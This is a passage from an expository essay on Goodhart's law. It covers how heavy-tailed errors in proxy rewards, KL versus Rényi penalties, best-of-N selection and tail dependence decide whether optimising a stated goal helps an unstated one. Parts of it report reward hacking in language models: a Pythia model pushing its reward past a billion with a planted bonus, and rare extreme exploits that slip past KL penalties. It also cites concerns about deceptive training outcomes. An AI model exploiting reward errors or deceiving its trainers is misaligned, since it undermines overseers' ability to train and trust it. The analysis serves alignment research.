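times as likely to get through. If Q(v) is close to 1 for all the options that matter, selection leaves the distribution of the goal as it was. Kwa and colleagues choose a cutoff h(t) that grows with t, but slowly, and divide the possible values of the goal into four regions.

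1. **Below −h(t).** These options are so bad that they need an error even larger than t. Selection makes them rarer, and they were already too rare to affect the average much.
2. **Between −h(t) and h(t).** Nearly all options are here. The error's tail is so flat that raising or lowering the required error by h(t) barely changes the chance of getting it. For the error in the table, with a threshold of 1,000 and a cutoff of 10, the chance changes by at most about 3 percent. These options therefore keep almost their original proportions, and their average hardly moves.
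3. **Between h(t) and t − h(t).** These options need a large goal and a large error at the same time. For subexponential errors that is far less likely than one giant error, by more than a factor of t. Since the goal here is less than t, the region adds almost nothing to the average.
4. **Above t − h(t).** Here the goal is large enough to reach the threshold almost alone. Such options could dominate the average even if they were rare, as they do with exponents of 3.5 and 3. The fourth condition makes them too rare for that.

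Only the second region still counts in the limit, and its average is the one the goal started with.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N selection, with N up to 65,536 and 100 trials for each setting. The overall correlation between proxy and goal was about 0.89 in all but the most extreme case. With normal errors, the goal's value kept rising as N grew. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, it peaked when N was around 100 to 1,000 and then began to decline, while in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection hardly improved the goal at all. People can easily draw a few hundred options, so such a decline could happen in practice.

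But the return can also be very slow. Suppose the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. This error is subexponential, so by Theorem 5 the goal's average must eventually return to 0.5. Yet it is still 0.58 at a threshold that fewer than one option in 10^70 reaches. An error can therefore meet the definition of heavy-tailed but behave like a light-tailed one at any pressure people could apply.

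### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Developers who train a language model on a reward often subtract a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from its starting version. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will keep its outputs in the range where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, because a model can get a very large reward on rare occasions and otherwise behave as before.

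Their Theorem 1 holds for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores. Some other distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. To build it, pick a high score t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else slightly to make room. Since the favoured scores are all above t, the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about

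(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the scores follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1. Their average is 2, and one answer in a trillion scores above a million. If a new model gives such answers once in 10,000 tries, its average score is about 202. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.0017 nats, less than a hundredth of the divergence from drawing two answers and keeping the better one. A model that gives answers scoring above a billion once in 10 million tries has the same average score, and its divergence is about 700 times smaller.

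Theorem 3 extends this to language models. A model builds its text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A model could therefore, in principle, produce any such reweighting of finished texts.

Theorem 2 shows that if the true goal is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can raise its average only slightly. Together, the theorems show that the reward can grow without limit while the goal's average ends up no higher than in the starting model. The theorems don't require the error to be independent of the goal, but without independence the goal's average might fall if the rare high-reward answers are bad enough.

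These theorems prove that such a model exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty will more likely make both the reward and the divergence very large, which leaves room for the goal to improve. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once the reward is large, a system can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by maintaining the quality of its other answers.

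One experiment trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a penalty on KL divergence. It used an existing reward model as the true goal and added a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Although the training adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a low target, the reward eventually passed a billion and the model filled its answers with "the". The experiment shows that training can find a planted heavy-tailed error, but not how common such errors are in real reward models.

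One remedy is a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the *Rényi divergence*, which punishes large increases in probability more severely. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, where the average is over the original distribution. In the Pareto example, both of the new models have an order-2 divergence of about 9.2 nats, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer makes it cheaper. (Heavier tails need a higher order.)

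Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than power laws. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the goal improves, only that the expected reward stays finite.

Another remedy is to compress the scores, for example by taking their logarithm. This can make a KL penalty effective again, but it doesn't change the result of best-of-N, because a strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking, so the same option wins. Compression can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that, if its developers capped the reward, would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

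### When the error does not win

If the goal has the heavier tail, Theorem 5 applies with the goal and the error exchanged, so the error returns to its average and extreme scores come almost entirely from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both also follow power laws, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy works best when selection is strongest.

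It is hard to know which tail is heavier in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users produces heavy-tailed errors. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change people's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was 0.8. But the setting with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction available was 56,539. This is partly because the formula for satisfaction gives extremely high values when a suggestion matches a user's taste almost exactly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

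*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a harmful outcome is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in many directions that the proxy ignores and nobody can measure the error's tail in advance. But its further claim that people can avoid a decline only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal is too strong. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, a bounded goal with exponential errors levels off without declining, even though the errors have the thicker tail. And if errors are independent of the goal, any decline stops at the goal's average, so a result worse than the starting point requires some dependence between the error and the goal.

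### Back to which average?

A return to the average may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the average option is like. If a language model's answers are already good on average, returning to that average loses only the improvement. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a much worse starting point, in which people generate random 10,000-bit strings and keep those that human readers rate highly, hoping to get AI safety research. The average string is gibberish, so a return to the average produces no useful research.

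For some tasks, an average result is worse than doing nothing. A person who picks wild mushrooms with a useless guidebook does no worse than someone who picks at random, but picking at random can be fatal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, random behaviour is safe, so returning to it would prevent the catastrophe.

### Does this apply to an omitted goal?

Theorem 5 requires an independent error, and omitting a goal doesn't generally produce one. The theorem applies directly to an unstated goal only if the stated goal is a noisy measurement of it. A tomato plant's yield, for example, is not a noisy measurement of how its tomatoes taste.

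The argument still works if the stated and unstated goals share a cause. Suppose a school's exam results are the sum of the quality of its teaching and the effect of leaked exam papers, while its pupils' curiosity depends on the teaching and on other things unrelated to exams. If the effect of leaks is independent of the other factors and has a heavy enough tail, then by Theorem 5 the schools with the highest exam results have an unusually large effect from leaks but only average teaching. Their pupils' curiosity is therefore average too, even though curiosity and exam results are positively correlated across all schools.

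An unstated goal falls back to its ordinary level only if whatever produces the extreme scores has no effect of its own on that goal. If the schools that chase leaked exam papers also drop everything that isn't on the exam, their pupils' curiosity can end up below average. The tomato mutation that affects both colour and sugar is a real example of such a link, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's main example has a similar link between the error and the goal.

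## The case that unstated goals improve along with the stated ones

Whatever produces an extreme score on the stated goals may also help the unstated ones. Good teaching, for example, can raise both exam results and curiosity. Optimists expect such links to be common, and to hold well enough among top scorers that selecting on the stated goals also improves the unstated ones.

### One source for many virtues

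John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) applies this idea to AI. Wentworth observes that neural networks that learn only to predict their data often represent a concept like "tree" very simply, sometimes in a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about an object that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no noticeable difference at a distance, so a network with limited capacity predicts better if it ignores them. Wentworth thinks human values are probably similar, and gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems would learn a simple representation of them from prediction alone.

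People would then train the system on feedback, which is only a proxy for what they want. A system that already represents human values can score well by acting on them, which would also serve wants that the score leaves out.

Wentworth doesn't think this is the likely outcome. It requires feedback good enough for human values to predict it well, but so noisy that the system can't do better by modelling how people produced it. This window "may not even exist". He puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent if the simple representation exists, and at about 10 percent overall.

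Others have since become more confident. In the classic story, pressure on proxies gives AI systems values that people don't share. Adrià Garriga-Alonso contrasts this in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* with the systems he sees, which he calls "really nice and somewhat naive". He also co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the source of the theorem about goals falling back to their average. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The article itself describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

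These views depend on how particular AI systems behave. The statistical arguments for optimism are more general and apply equally to plants and schools.

### What a positive correlation is worth

Suppose the stated goal S and the unstated goal Y are jointly normal with a positive correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Then

E[Y | S = s] = ρs.

Each standard deviation gained on the stated goal raises the expected unstated goal by ρ standard deviations, and this never stops.

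If the correlation is 0.5, an option at the one-in-a-million mark is 4.75 standard deviations above average on the stated goal and typically about 2.4 above on the unstated one. That puts it in roughly the top 1 percent for the unstated goal, though selecting directly on that goal would have gained twice as much.

The result is also fairly dependable. Among options with the same stated score, the unstated goal has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), or 0.87 here, however high the score is. Only about one in 330 options at the one-in-a-million mark is below average on the unstated goal. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the typical option at that mark is better on the unstated goal than 68 percent of the pool.

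The correlation between the goal and the stated score among top scorers makes the goal's improvement look smaller than it is, because it measures only how those top scorers differ from one another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error are both normal, this correlation fades to zero, though extremely slowly. With an overall correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.11 within the top one in a million, where the stated scores are nearly the same, with a standard deviation of only about 0.19.

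### Errors with light tails

The normal case is also an example of a proxy with an independent error. Dividing the stated score by ρ doesn't change the ranking, and the result can be written as

S/ρ = Y + error,

where the error is normal and independent of Y. At a correlation of 0.5, the error's standard deviation is 1.73 times the goal's. The score is therefore a noisy measurement of the unstated goal, and a rather poor one, but selecting on it still works.

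Kwa and colleagues extend this result beyond normal distributions. Their Theorem 6 is the optimistic counterpart of the theorem about falling back. As before, M = G + X is the proxy, G the goal and X the error. It has three conditions:

- G and X are independent.
- G has a finite mean and no upper limit.
- The ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The conclusion is that E[G | M > t] grows without limit as the threshold t rises.

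The last condition means each further unit of error is harder to reach than the one before. About 6 percent of normally distributed errors above 2 standard deviations are also above 3, but only one in 40,000 of those above 10 is also above 11.

To see why this is enough, we can compare the options below any goal level c with those above c + 1. An option below c needs an error greater than t − c to pass the threshold, while an error of t − c − 1 is always enough for an option above c + 1. As t rises, the third condition makes the larger error vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one. Options above c + 1 always exist because the goal has no upper limit, so among the options that pass, they eventually far outnumber those below c. This holds for any c, so the expected goal has no upper bound as t rises.

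Theorem 4 gives a similar guarantee for training with a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The expected goal under the best possible policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero, provided that the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, the goal has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution.

This follows from the form of the best policy, which multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β) = e^(G/β) · e^(X/β). Because the error X is independent of the goal G, the factor e^(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of G. The policy therefore improves the goal exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. If the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its expected value rises by 1/β. Some of the KL divergence is wasted on increasing the error, and the wasted share is half if the error is also normal with the same variance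 as the goal.

Real errors may not be independent or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

### Where a goal with a maximum ends up

Many goals, such as the share of tests a program passes, have a maximum. For such goals, Gui and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both light and heavy tails, again assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

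The theorem depends on how much more likely an option is to reach an extreme score when it needs one unit less of error to get there. If the logarithm of the error's density falls at rate λ in the far tail, the option is about e^λ times as likely to reach that score.

With normal errors, λ grows without limit, so only the best options could plausibly have produced an extreme score, and the expected value of the goal approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, λ and the advantage of the better options both settle at constants, so the expected value levels off between the goal's average and its maximum. With heavier tails, λ falls to zero, and the expected value returns to the average.

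The table shows this for a goal that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the share of power-law errors above a threshold falls by a factor of eight when the threshold doubles. Each cell gives the expected value of the goal, followed by the ratio of the best option's chance of reaching the score to the worst option's.

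| Score of at least | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 (7 times) | 0.58 (2.7 times) | 0.67 (8 times) |
| 5 | 0.79 (110 times) | 0.58 (2.7 times) | 0.56 (2 times) |
| 10 | 0.89 (15,000 times) | 0.58 (2.7 times) | 0.53 (1.4 times) |

At a score of 2, the proxy with power-law error gives the best result of the three, so a test at moderate pressure could favour the only one that later loses its gains.

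The level of the plateau depends on the scale b of the Laplace error, which is its average size. For a uniform goal between 0 and 1, it is

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ, with λ = 1/b.

The plateau is 0.58 for an error scale of 1, 0.81 for a scale of 0.2 and 0.95 for 0.05. Larger errors lower it towards the average of 0.5, but never below that average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach the same formula for exponential errors, which have the same upper tail as Laplace errors but are never negative. They attribute the plateau to exponential errors being memoryless. However high the threshold, the errors above it exceed it by the same amount on average, so raising the threshold does not change the makeup of the selected group. With an average error of 0.2, the plateau starts as soon as selection keeps only the top 20 percent, and keeping only the top one in a billion gives the same 0.81.

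A good result in the limit doesn't rule out a temporary fall in the unstated goal. Gui and colleagues show that no such fall occurs if the error is independent and its density is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Normal and Laplace errors both meet this condition. Under best-of-N, the expected goal then never declines as N grows, whatever the goal's own distribution. The condition is as weak as it can be, because for any error that fails it, there is a goal with just two possible values whose expected level falls as the score rises over part of the range of scores.

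Their simulations agree. With up to 512 draws, neither normal nor Laplace errors produced a clear decline. Student-t errors, which have power-law tails, produced a decline at every correlation tested when they had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom (fewer means a heavier tail). With 30 degrees of freedom, the goal's value was still rising at 512 draws, although it must eventually return to its average.

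### A shared cause with a long tail

An unstated goal can also improve if the score doesn't measure it at all, as long as both depend on the same thing. The simplest model of this has one common factor F:

S = aF + noise, and Y = bF + separate noise,

where a and b are positive and the two noises are independent of F and of each other. In a school, F might be the quality of teaching, S the exam results and Y the pupils' curiosity. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, studied the link between a single trait and its factor in the stock market, where the factor is the return on the whole market and the trait is the return on one company's shares.

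Suppose that the factor and the noise both have power-law tails. As with an extreme score under heavy-tailed error, an extreme trait value then almost always has a single source, either the factor or the noise. The upper tail dependence between the trait and the factor is the chance that the source was the factor. If the factor has the heavier tail, this chance is 1, and if the noise does, it is 0. If both tails have the same exponent ν, it is

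1 / (1 + (σ/a)^ν),

where σ is the scale of the noise relative to that of the factor.

*Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, by the same authors, extends this to two traits. The upper tail dependence between the traits equals the weaker of their tail dependences on the factor. This is because separate noises almost never produce two extremes at once, so both traits are extreme together only if the factor is large enough to make both extreme.

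For example, suppose the exponent is 3 and a and b are both 1. If the noise in exam results has half the scale of teaching quality, the link between exam results and teaching quality is 8/9. If the noise in curiosity has the same scale as teaching quality, the link between curiosity and teaching quality is 1/2. The tail dependence between exam results and curiosity is then 1/2, so at a very strict cutoff about half of the schools with the best exam results also have the most curious pupils, compared with almost none if the two were unrelated.

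The pattern also holds without power laws. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth, 2018) analyses factors that multiply two traits instead of adding to them. Such a factor typically makes joint extremes more common when its tail is similar to or heavier than those of the quantities it multiplies, and typically leaves them unchanged when its tail is distinctly lighter.

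Krupskii, Huser and Genton (2015), in *Factor Copula Models for Replicated Spatial Data*, worked out the case in which the noises are normal and the factor adds equally to both traits. A factor with a tail heavier than exponential gives a tail dependence of 1, and one with a lighter tail gives 0. An exponential factor gives a value in between, about 0.48 if the noises are uncorrelated and the factor's average size equals their standard deviation. This contradicts Malevergne and Sornette's broader claim that an exponential factor never creates tail dependence, whatever the noise.

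The unstated goal can still improve when tail dependence is zero, depending on which noise is heavy-tailed. If it is the noise in exam results, curiosity falls back to average, as in the case of the leaked papers. If only the noise in curiosity is heavy-tailed, the top schools by exam results still have excellent teaching, and their pupils are more curious than most. The most curious pupils of all are at other schools, where something unrelated to teaching had a huge effect on curiosity. *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, another paper by Malevergne and Sornette, points out that an extreme factor still almost always produces a large trait value in this situation.

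Real shared causes can be weaker than the examples suggest. *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* used the factor model to estimate the tail dependence of 12 large American stocks on the Standard & Poor's 500 index in the 1990s. For large gains, the estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The market affects these stocks, but their most extreme gains mostly had other causes.

### When the link breaks or reverses

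A shared cause can account for much of the difference among ordinary options but hardly any among the best ones. For example, once every pupil at a school has mastered the syllabus, better teaching can't raise exam results, so the remaining differences come from other things, such as leaked exam papers.

Wentworth's window is an example of the same problem. A system may use its representation of human values while that is the best way to score well, but a stronger optimiser or cleaner data may reveal that modelling the feedback process scores higher. Wentworth expects the main failure to be deception, meaning that training favours systems that look as if they work. People who try several systems and keep the ones that seem good are also selecting on a proxy.

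*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the correlation of good behaviours in language models a good sign and says that relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than its authors had expected. But it argues that many things correlate with real goodness and still sometimes diverge from it, so the outcome would probably be bad if a superintelligence optimized hard for whatever the model had learned. This prediction concerns much greater pressure than the experiments applied, so their results can't show whether it is correct.

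The argument from light tails has a similar weakness. If one error in a billion comes from a heavy-tailed source and the rest are normally distributed, a bounded goal still returns to its average in the limit of strong optimization, according to the theorem of Gui and colleagues. But tests on a few thousand options would almost certainly show only improvement.

A shared cause may also raise the stated score while lowering the unstated goal. If b is negative in the factor model, the same formulas give the chance that an option with an extreme stated score is in the extreme *bottom* of the unstated goal, provided the noise has equally heavy tails on both sides. A heavy-tailed cause is then the worst kind. AI training can produce causes of either sign. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that began identifying as Adolf Hitler after training on 90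 innocuous biographical facts, but also suggests that good behaviour might spread in the same way.

Finally, an unstated goal can improve and still not be good enough. Suppose the stated and unstated goals have a correlation of 0.5, and people need an option at least 4 standard deviations above average on the unstated goal. About one option in 30,000 meets that standard, so someone who could measure the unstated goal directly would find one fairly easily. But the expected unstated score reaches 4 only when the stated score is 8, which about one option in 1.6 quadrillion reaches. At a stated score that one option in a million reaches, only 3 percent of options are good enough on the unstated goal.

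More pressure is often an inefficient way to close such a gap. When the errors are normal and the goal is uniformly distributed, a result of Gui and colleagues implies that halving the remaining distance to the maximum requires raising the number of draws to roughly its fourth power, for example from a million to 10^24. With a Laplace error of scale 0.2, no amount of pressure raises the expected goal value from 0.81 to 0.9, but halving the error scale does.

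The problem also grows with the number of unstated goals. Suppose there are a hundred, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the score and otherwise unrelated. If an option's score is one in a million, each goal is very likely to be above average, but there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one is below. That hardly matters if the goals can make up for one another, but it matters a great deal if losing a single one can ruin the result, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that lacks only boredom.

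## What tail dependence settles and what it leaves open

Upper tail dependence measures how often two quantities are extremely high together. It shows whether the options with the most extreme scores on a stated goal are equally extreme on an unstated one, but that alone doesn't determine what strong selection on the stated goal will do to the unstated one. The unstated goal can improve without limit even when the tail dependence is zero, and high tail dependence doesn't rule out a serious risk of disaster.

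### Four copulas that look alike on most options

To calculate tail dependence, rank every option from 0 to 1 on the stated goal S and again on the unstated goal Y. The copula C(u, u) is the share of options that rank at or below u on both. Subtracting the options at or below u on S, and then those at or below u on Y, takes away 2u of the pool but subtracts the options that are low on both twice. The share above u on both is therefore 1 − 2u + C(u, u). Since a share of 1 − u ranks above u on S, the upper tail dependence is

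λ = lim [1 − 2u + C(u, u)] / (1 − u), as u approaches 1.

The Gaussian copula comes from the normal distribution, and the Student t copula comes from the heavier-tailed Student t distribution. The Gumbel copula ties the top ranks together, and the Clayton copula the bottom ranks. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (Davison, Padoan and Ribatet, 2012), a review of methods for modelling extreme rainfall, gives the formula for the Student t copula. *Teleconnected warm and cold extremes of North American wintertime temperatures* (Krock, Monahan and Stein, 2022) lists the formulas for the other families too.

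For each of the four copulas in the table, two options picked at random come in the same order on both goals 75 percent of the time. This requires a correlation ρ of 0.71 for the Gaussian and Student t copulas, and a parameter θ of 2 for the other two. The Student t copula has ν = 4 degrees of freedom, and T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The last column gives the expected rank of Y as the rank of S approaches the top.

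| Copula | Upper tail dependence | Value here | Same limit for the bottom ranks | Expected rank of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 if ρ < 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Student t | 2T(−√[(ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)]) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Gumbel | 2 − 2^(1/θ) | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| Clayton | 0 | 0 | 0.71 (2^(−1/θ)) | 0.75 |

The Gaussian and Clayton copulas both have zero upper tail dependence, but the expected rank of the unstated goal rises to the top under the Gaussian copula and levels off at the 75th percentile under the Clayton copula. It levels off because, once an option ranks high on S, a still higher rank carries almost no further information about Y. The Student t copula has substantial tail dependence, yet it leads to a lower expected rank than the Gaussian copula.

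### Zero in the limit, but not before it

Statisticians call two quantities with zero upper tail dependence *asymptotically independent*. The name can mislead, because such quantities may be closely related at any cutoff people could use. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) recounts Sibuya's 1960 observation that normal variables are asymptotically independent at every correlation below 1. If both goals are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 13 percent of the options in the top 1 percent on the stated goal are also in the top 1 percent on the unstated goal. The share falls to about 5 percent at a cutoff of one in a thousand and 0.45 percent at one in a million. It approaches zero as the cutoff tightens, but at one in a million it is still about 4,500 times what it would be for unrelated goals.

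The definition of tail dependence uses the same cutoff for both goals. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) points out that this can understate how much extremes cluster, since they may cluster where the two ranks are high but unequal. For the Gaussian copula, however, the paper proves that equal cutoffs give the maximum dependence.

Ledford and Tawn introduced a finer measure, the *coefficient of tail dependence* η, which describes how fast the overlap vanishes as the cutoff rises. If a share p of the options is above the cutoff on each goal, the share above it on both is roughly p^(1/η) when p is small. Unrelated goals have an overlap of p², so η is 1/2. Goals with positive tail dependence have an overlap proportional to p, so η is 1. Values between 1/2 and 1 mean that high ranks still go together, but less and less often as the cutoff rises. Values below 1/2 mean that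 high ranks on one goal make high ranks on the other rarer. Ghosh (2014), in *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient*, gives η as (1 + ρ)/2 for normal variables with correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, η is 0.75, and the share of top options on the stated goal that are also top options on the unstated goal shrinks roughly as the cube root of p.

Coles, Heffernan and Tawn later rescaled η to a more familiar measure, χ̄ (chi-bar) = 2η − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals the ordinary correlation for normal variables. De Carvalho and Ramos pair χ̄ with the upper tail dependence. If the tail dependence is positive, χ̄ is always 1, so only the tail dependence shows how strong the link is. If the tail dependence is zero, χ̄ shows how much of a link remains at high but finite thresholds.

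Real data don't always show which of these cases applies. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, studied 729 weeks of losses on JP Morgan, Citibank and IBM shares. At every threshold they tried, the losses of the two banks were consistent with tail dependence, and those of JP Morgan and IBM were not. For Citibank and IBM, the result depended on the threshold.

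### Better or worse with no tail dependence

Normal goals with a correlation of 0.5 improve together without limit, as in the optimistic case, but their upper tail dependence is zero. A typical option at the one-in-a-million mark on S is only in about the top 1 percent on Y. This is a large improvement, but it isn't extreme enough to count towards tail dependence in the limit.

Under a Gaussian copula with positive correlation, a higher rank on S raises the chance that Y exceeds any given level, so the average of Y rises whether or not Y is normally distributed.

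If the correlation is −0.5 instead, strong selection on S drives Y down without limit, yet tail dependence is zero between high S and low Y, as well as between high S and high Y. It is zero between high S and low Y because an option at the one-in-a-million mark on S is typically only in about the bottom 1 percent on Y.

| Correlation of normal goals | Upper tail dependence | Opposite-corner dependence | χ̄ | Average Y where S is 4 standard deviations up |
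|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 above |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 below |

Whether the *total* falls depends on how much people care about what the score omits. For normal variables and a total of S + wY, where w is the weight on the unstated goal, each unit of S changes the expected total by

1 + wρ · (standard deviation of Y) / (standard deviation of S).

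When S and Y have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.5, the total falls only if people care more than twice as much about Y as about S. With a correlation of −0.1, they would have to care more than ten times as much.

Many small losses can together lower the total. If the score omits twenty goals, each with the same weight and spread as S and a correlation of −0.1 with it, each one-unit increase in S lowers the omitted goals by two units combined. The total, including S, then falls by one unit. With only five such goals, it would rise by half a unit. A pessimist who believes that a score omits many goals therefore needs to assume only that most of them have a weak negative correlation with it.

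Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a related guarantee. If the true goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected goal rises without limit whatever their correlation, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Their formula also shows what happens outside that condition. For a high threshold m on the proxy, the expected goal is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The denominator is the variance of the proxy, so the sign depends on a + c, which is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. In the example with equal spreads and a correlation of −0.5, the guarantee applies only if people care less about Y than about S. The total keeps rising until they care twice as much, so there is a range in which the guarantee fails but the outcome is still good.

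These results about the total depend on the normal distribution as well as on the copula. *On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula* (2023) finds that the joint extremes of heavy-tailed quantities with a Gaussian copula behave quite differently from those of normal quantities with the same copula. For example, suppose the score omits a loss, and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 links higher stated scores to larger losses. If the loss is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a stated score 5 standard deviations above average adds 2.5 to the expected loss. If the loss follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, it averages 2 across all options but about 50 at that score. The copula is the same in both cases, but the gain of 5 on the stated goal outweighs the expected loss only when the loss is normal.

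### All four corners

Most work on joint extremes considers only cases where both variables are high or both are low. Krock and colleagues needed the cases where one is high and the other is low, because extreme winter warmth in Alaska sometimes coincides with extreme cold much farther south, when a ridge of high pressure blocks the usual flow of air. For someone optimising a stated goal, the two cases to watch are those where S is extremely high and Y is either extremely high or extremely low.

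The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence in any corner unless the correlation is exactly 1 or −1, while the Student t copula has it in all four. The Student t formula for the opposite corners is the formula for the upper corner with the sign of the correlation reversed.

With 4 degrees of freedom and zero correlation, each corner has a tail dependence of 0.076. Among options in the best millionth on the stated goal, nearly 8 percent are also in the best millionth on the unstated goal, and the same share are in the worst millionth. If the goals were independent, each share would be one in a million. The average on the unstated goal doesn't change if its distribution is symmetric, because the good and bad extremes cancel.

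This happens because a pair of values with this Student t distribution can be generated by drawing two independent normal values and multiplying both by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large. An option with a large factor is far from average in every respect, as a radical new design might be. Choosing the highest values of S favours options with a large factor, but the factor does not affect whether Y is above or below average. If both goals follow this distribution, Y has a standard deviation of 1.4 across all options and 5.9 among options where S equals 10, a score that about one option in 3,600 exceeds.

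Tail dependence gives a precise meaning to Russell's remark that an optimiser will often set the variables it ignores to extreme values. This only requires that options that are unusual in one way tend to be unusual in others. It does not require competition for resources or a tendency for the unstated goal to get worse on average.

Selecting strongly on S can make a catastrophic value of Y much more likely even if the average of Y doesn't change. Suppose an option is ruinous if Y is in its bottom 0.1 percent. Among the top 0.1 percent of options on S, about 8 percent are ruinous. When S is 100, which about one option in 33 million exceeds, the chance of ruin is 44 percent. This chance approaches one half as S rises, because Y becomes so spread out that the threshold for ruin is close to the centre relative to the spread. Strong selection is also harmful when people want Y to be moderate.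 For example, if Y is the temperature of a room and the unstated goal is to keep it near a comfortable level, extreme selection on S makes a comfortable temperature less likely even though the average stays the same.

With a correlation of 0.5 and still 4 degrees of freedom, the tail dependence is 0.25 in the upper corner and only 0.012 in the opposite corner. S looks like a good proxy because the average of Y rises by half a unit for each unit of S, but the opposite-corner figure understates the danger. Its cutoff for an extremely low Y becomes stricter as the selection on S does. At extreme scores, the chance that Y falls below any fixed level, however bad, approaches about one in eight. Under a Gaussian copula with the same correlation, which has no tail dependence, that chance goes to zero.

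With a correlation of −0.5, the tail dependence values of the two corners swap. The upper tail dependence is 0.012, which is positive, so χ̄ is 1, its maximum. But the average of Y falls by half a unit for each unit increase in S. Neither a positive tail dependence nor a high χ̄ therefore guarantees that the unstated goal improves.

### Why ordinary correlation cannot tell these apart

Two goals with a correlation of 0.5 can have an upper tail dependence of zero, as under the Gaussian copula, or 0.25, as under the Student t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. A moderate amount of data may not distinguish the two cases. Among 1,000 options, ten are in the top 1 percent on the stated goal. On average, about three of those ten would also be in the top 1 percent on the unstated goal under the Student t copula, and about one under the Gaussian copula, a difference that chance alone could easily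 produce.

Credit markets provide a precedent. Before 2008, banks and rating agencies widely used a Gaussian copula to estimate the chance that many borrowers would default together. Under that copula, joint extremes become rarer relative to single ones as the extremes grow more severe. In the crisis, defaults clustered much more than the models had allowed for. Part of the error came from estimating the correlations from years when house prices were rising.

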